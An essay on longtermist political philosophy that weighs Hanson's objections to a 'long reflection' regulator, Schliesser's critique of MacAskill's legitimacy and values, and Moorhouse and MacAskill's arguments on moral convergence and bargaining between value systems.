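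Hanson's post on the long reflection explains why he expects the authority to grow. Ordinary choices about work, family and technology tend to move together, and within a few decades they add up to changes that people could reverse only with enormous difficulty. To prevent such changes for centuries, a government would have to interfere far more than it would to prevent a nuclear war. People would get used to a static world and come to think it ideal. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, any small group could keep it going forever. Hanson also quotes the critic Felix Stocker, who asks why people who had managed to do philosophy together for 10,000 years would ever want to stop.

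One reply is to forbid much less. A commenter in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, another forum discussion, proposes allowing changes that are extremely hard to reverse and forbidding only those that are irreversible even in principle. Hanson answers that almost nothing except extinction is irreversible if people are willing to devote enough resources to reversing it. So the rule would have to include a limit on those resources, and somebody would have to set it. Ord shares part of Hanson's worry. He warns that a world government with a single point of control might lock in bad values, and he prefers only the minimum binding rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone.

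The best reply is that a world without any such authority isn't safe either. Suppose the risk that some dictator or company takes over is 30% without a regulator and 5% with one, but the regulator has a 10% chance of making itself permanent. The total risk with a regulator is then about 14.5%, so it is worth having, and would be unless its own chance of taking over were above about 26%. But Hanson thinks an outside takeover is unlikely even without a regulator. If that risk were only 3%, a regulator with a 10% chance of becoming permanent would make the world more dangerous, even if it prevented every other takeover. He and MacAskill can therefore agree that central power is dangerous and still disagree about whether to create it.

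Jefferson's idea of an expiry date would help with the veto. If the regulator's powers lapsed every 19 years unless most countries renewed them, no small group could prolong the pause forever. But a small group might be able to end it early, and the people who most want to end it might be planning a takeover of their own.

Another possibility is to do without a central authority. The *Book Review* points out that the Amish have something a little like a long reflection, since they adopt new things slowly and have almost no government. As a result, they also progress much more slowly. They can live this way partly because the country around them defends them, so their example doesn't show that a world of such communities could resist a would-be conqueror.

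### Which values the procedure imposes

The philosopher Eric Schliesser has criticized MacAskill's politics in a series of posts on the blog Crooked Timber. In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), he notes that conquest produced most of MacAskill's own examples of lasting lock-in, and thinks this should make people wary of locking anything in. MacAskill compares the present to the Hundred Schools of Thought, a time in ancient China when many philosophies flourished. Schliesser replies that this time is also called the Warring States period. He thinks the philosophies could flourish partly because there was no empire to suppress them, though he doesn't think diversity requires constant war. He complains that MacAskill pays too little attention to the institutions that prevent empires and sustain disagreement.

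Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, also objects that MacAskill and his movement presume to act as partial legislators for humanity, although nobody living gave them that authority and future people can't. MacAskill hopes that open-minded and "morally exploratory" values will guide the future. Schliesser says that someone who took moral disagreement seriously would also tolerate people who are closed-minded and don't want to explore. He draws on the political theorist Chandran Kukathas, who argued that our most basic interest is in not having to help pursue ends we find repugnant, rather than in choosing our own ends. Schliesser expects indignation and political resistance if MacAskill ignores that interest.

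MacAskill's defenders can say that a philosopher who publishes a proposal isn't legislating, and Schliesser grants that MacAskill suggests nothing illegal or improper. Future people haven't consented to any alternative either, and if the present generation does nothing, it also limits what they can do. In *The Freedom of Future People*, the philosopher Andreas Schmidt argues that liberals should count later people's freedom as well as restrictions on the living. He cites a German court that overturned a climate bill because it postponed too much of the work of cutting emissions.

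In *Longtermist political philosophy*, Barrett and Schmidt (2022) conclude that concern for the far future conflicts less with democracy and legitimacy than it first appears to. They discuss making institutions "better at getting better" through experiment and learning, rather than aiming at an ideal society. *Reason*'s reviewer finds a similar tolerance in MacAskill's book, which describes a good future as a compromise in which people with different worldviews each get most of what they want.

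These replies answer the charge that MacAskill wants to rule humanity, but closed-minded people could still object. A sect that wanted its children never to hear of another way of life would dislike guaranteed free speech as much as Westeren's range of options. A compromise would let adults be as closed-minded as they liked, provided that everyone learned that other ways of life existed and was free to leave. This requires much less than MacAskill's ideal of exploration, but it still puts each person's judgement above the community's, which the sect's elders may find repugnant.

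A Prospect review of MacAskill's book defends him by separating ordinary moral views from "meta-values" such as reason, reflection and empathy, which help a society improve. The distinction is useful, but people disagree about meta-values too. The loyalists, for example, might think it wrong even to consider some questions about one's mother. They would find it easier to accept a rule against jailing people for what they say than a duty to be reflective, because they could obey the rule without admiring it.

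### Would free people come to agree?

A fair procedure can't guarantee a good result. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether most people would find the right moral view and act on it if nothing stopped them. They think such wide convergence is unlikely. They also assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so near-agreement wouldn't be enough.

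Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that much of what people agree on is useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied desires matter both want to cure diseases. But as they gain the power to create exactly the lives they think best, they will want different things. The first might aim for bliss in which people hardly desire anything, which the second would find nearly worthless.

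Some agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, under pressure from the federal government, when its president reported a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may move apart as they do more. Two walkers who leave the same spot will still be close together after ten metres, whichever directions they choose, but may be far apart after a hundred miles.

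Past moral progress is also an uncertain guide. Women and enslaved people helped change minds by campaigning for themselves, which chickens can't do. People might also build digital minds that never complain about serving them, even if that servitude is bad.

Moorhouse and MacAskill then suggest that if there are objective moral truths, the correct view may seem so alien that people ignore it or prefer not to learn it. If there aren't, people who start from different intuitions have little reason to reach the same view. Even two people who want to maximize happiness could disagree about which of countless possible experiences are the happiest.

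The comparison with walkers may overstate the chance of divergence, because it assumes that nothing guides them. If good arguments pull people in the same direction, a longer walk could bring them closer together. Moorhouse and MacAskill think we should act mostly as though humans, aliens and AIs would broadly converge under good conditions, because our efforts would achieve more in such a world. Still, their doubts suggest that the worked example is optimistic in assuming an even chance of ending up right. MacAskill now estimates that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is 5% to 10% of what it could be, up from below 1% when he wrote *What We Owe the Future*.

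### Bargaining between value systems

Moorhouse and MacAskill revised their views upwards partly because people who disagree can trade. Suppose loyal and indifferent families have to decide how to run a country's old towns and its new cities. Out of 100 points, the loyal families give 80 to getting their way in the towns and 20 to the cities, and the indifferent families do the reverse. If they split control of both evenly, each side gets 50. If the loyal families run the towns and the indifferent families run the cities, each side gets 80.

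*Convergence and Compromise* applies the same reasoning to whole galaxies. One group might want an attractive version of ordinary human life, while another wants as much total happiness as possible. The first could have the Milky Way and the second every other galaxy we can reach, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. People can also share resources by creating what the essay calls a *hybrid good*. If some people value only bliss and others mainly value wisdom, they could build a society whose members are very blissful and very wise.

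In the worked example, dividing influence reduces risk but doesn't by itself raise the expected value of the future. If people with the right values are certain to control 30% of resources, and value rises in proportion to what they control, the future is worth 37, the same as if they had a 30% chance of controlling everything. But if trade lets those people achieve 80% of what they want, the future is worth 82.

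Such bargains depend on the two sides wanting different things. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine Annie and Bob, who both care most about worship but worship different gods, and Claudia, who cares most about the environment. Annie and Bob have more in common with each other than with Claudia, but each could probably make a better bargain with her. Bargaining is also hard with people who always want more. Someone who would be satisfied with one galaxy can trade away the rest, but two groups that each want as many galaxies as possible, for incompatible uses, have little to offer each other.

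Threats could do more harm than just preventing a bargain. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he gives her part of what he owns. Whether he gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than if she had never existed. Reliable contracts would make honest trades easier, but being able to make binding commitments would also make Alice's threat more believable. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that if bad things weigh more heavily than good ones, carrying out even a few threats could destroy most of the future's value. They aren't sure that rival groups would all accept a legal system that prevented this.

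If only a few people have power, the right view is less likely to be among theirs, and nobody can bargain for values that no powerful person holds. But under majority rule, a majority might ban something it mildly dislikes even if a minority cares about it more than anything else. A constitution that protects minorities would leave them with more to trade.

People could bargain over which descendants to have. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* (April 2026), one contributor contrasts people who think a great future must remain recognizably human with people who think it must be radically different, perhaps with AIs in charge, and suggests that the two groups might be able to compromise. Whether they can will depend partly on what the first group wants. Sharing the universe with radically different civilizations could satisfy them if they want a large, secure human civilization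 to exist somewhere, but not if they want no such civilizations to exist anywhere.

Loyalists who want close families to survive somewhere can make the bargain about towns and cities. It won't satisfy a woman who wants her own great-granddaughter, Ada, to be loyal, because Ada may move to the city. Ada also can't take part in a bargain made before her birth, and the families who divide the country may leave her generation with nothing to trade. They could instead set aside some land and money, and let her generation reopen the agreement once it knows what it wants.
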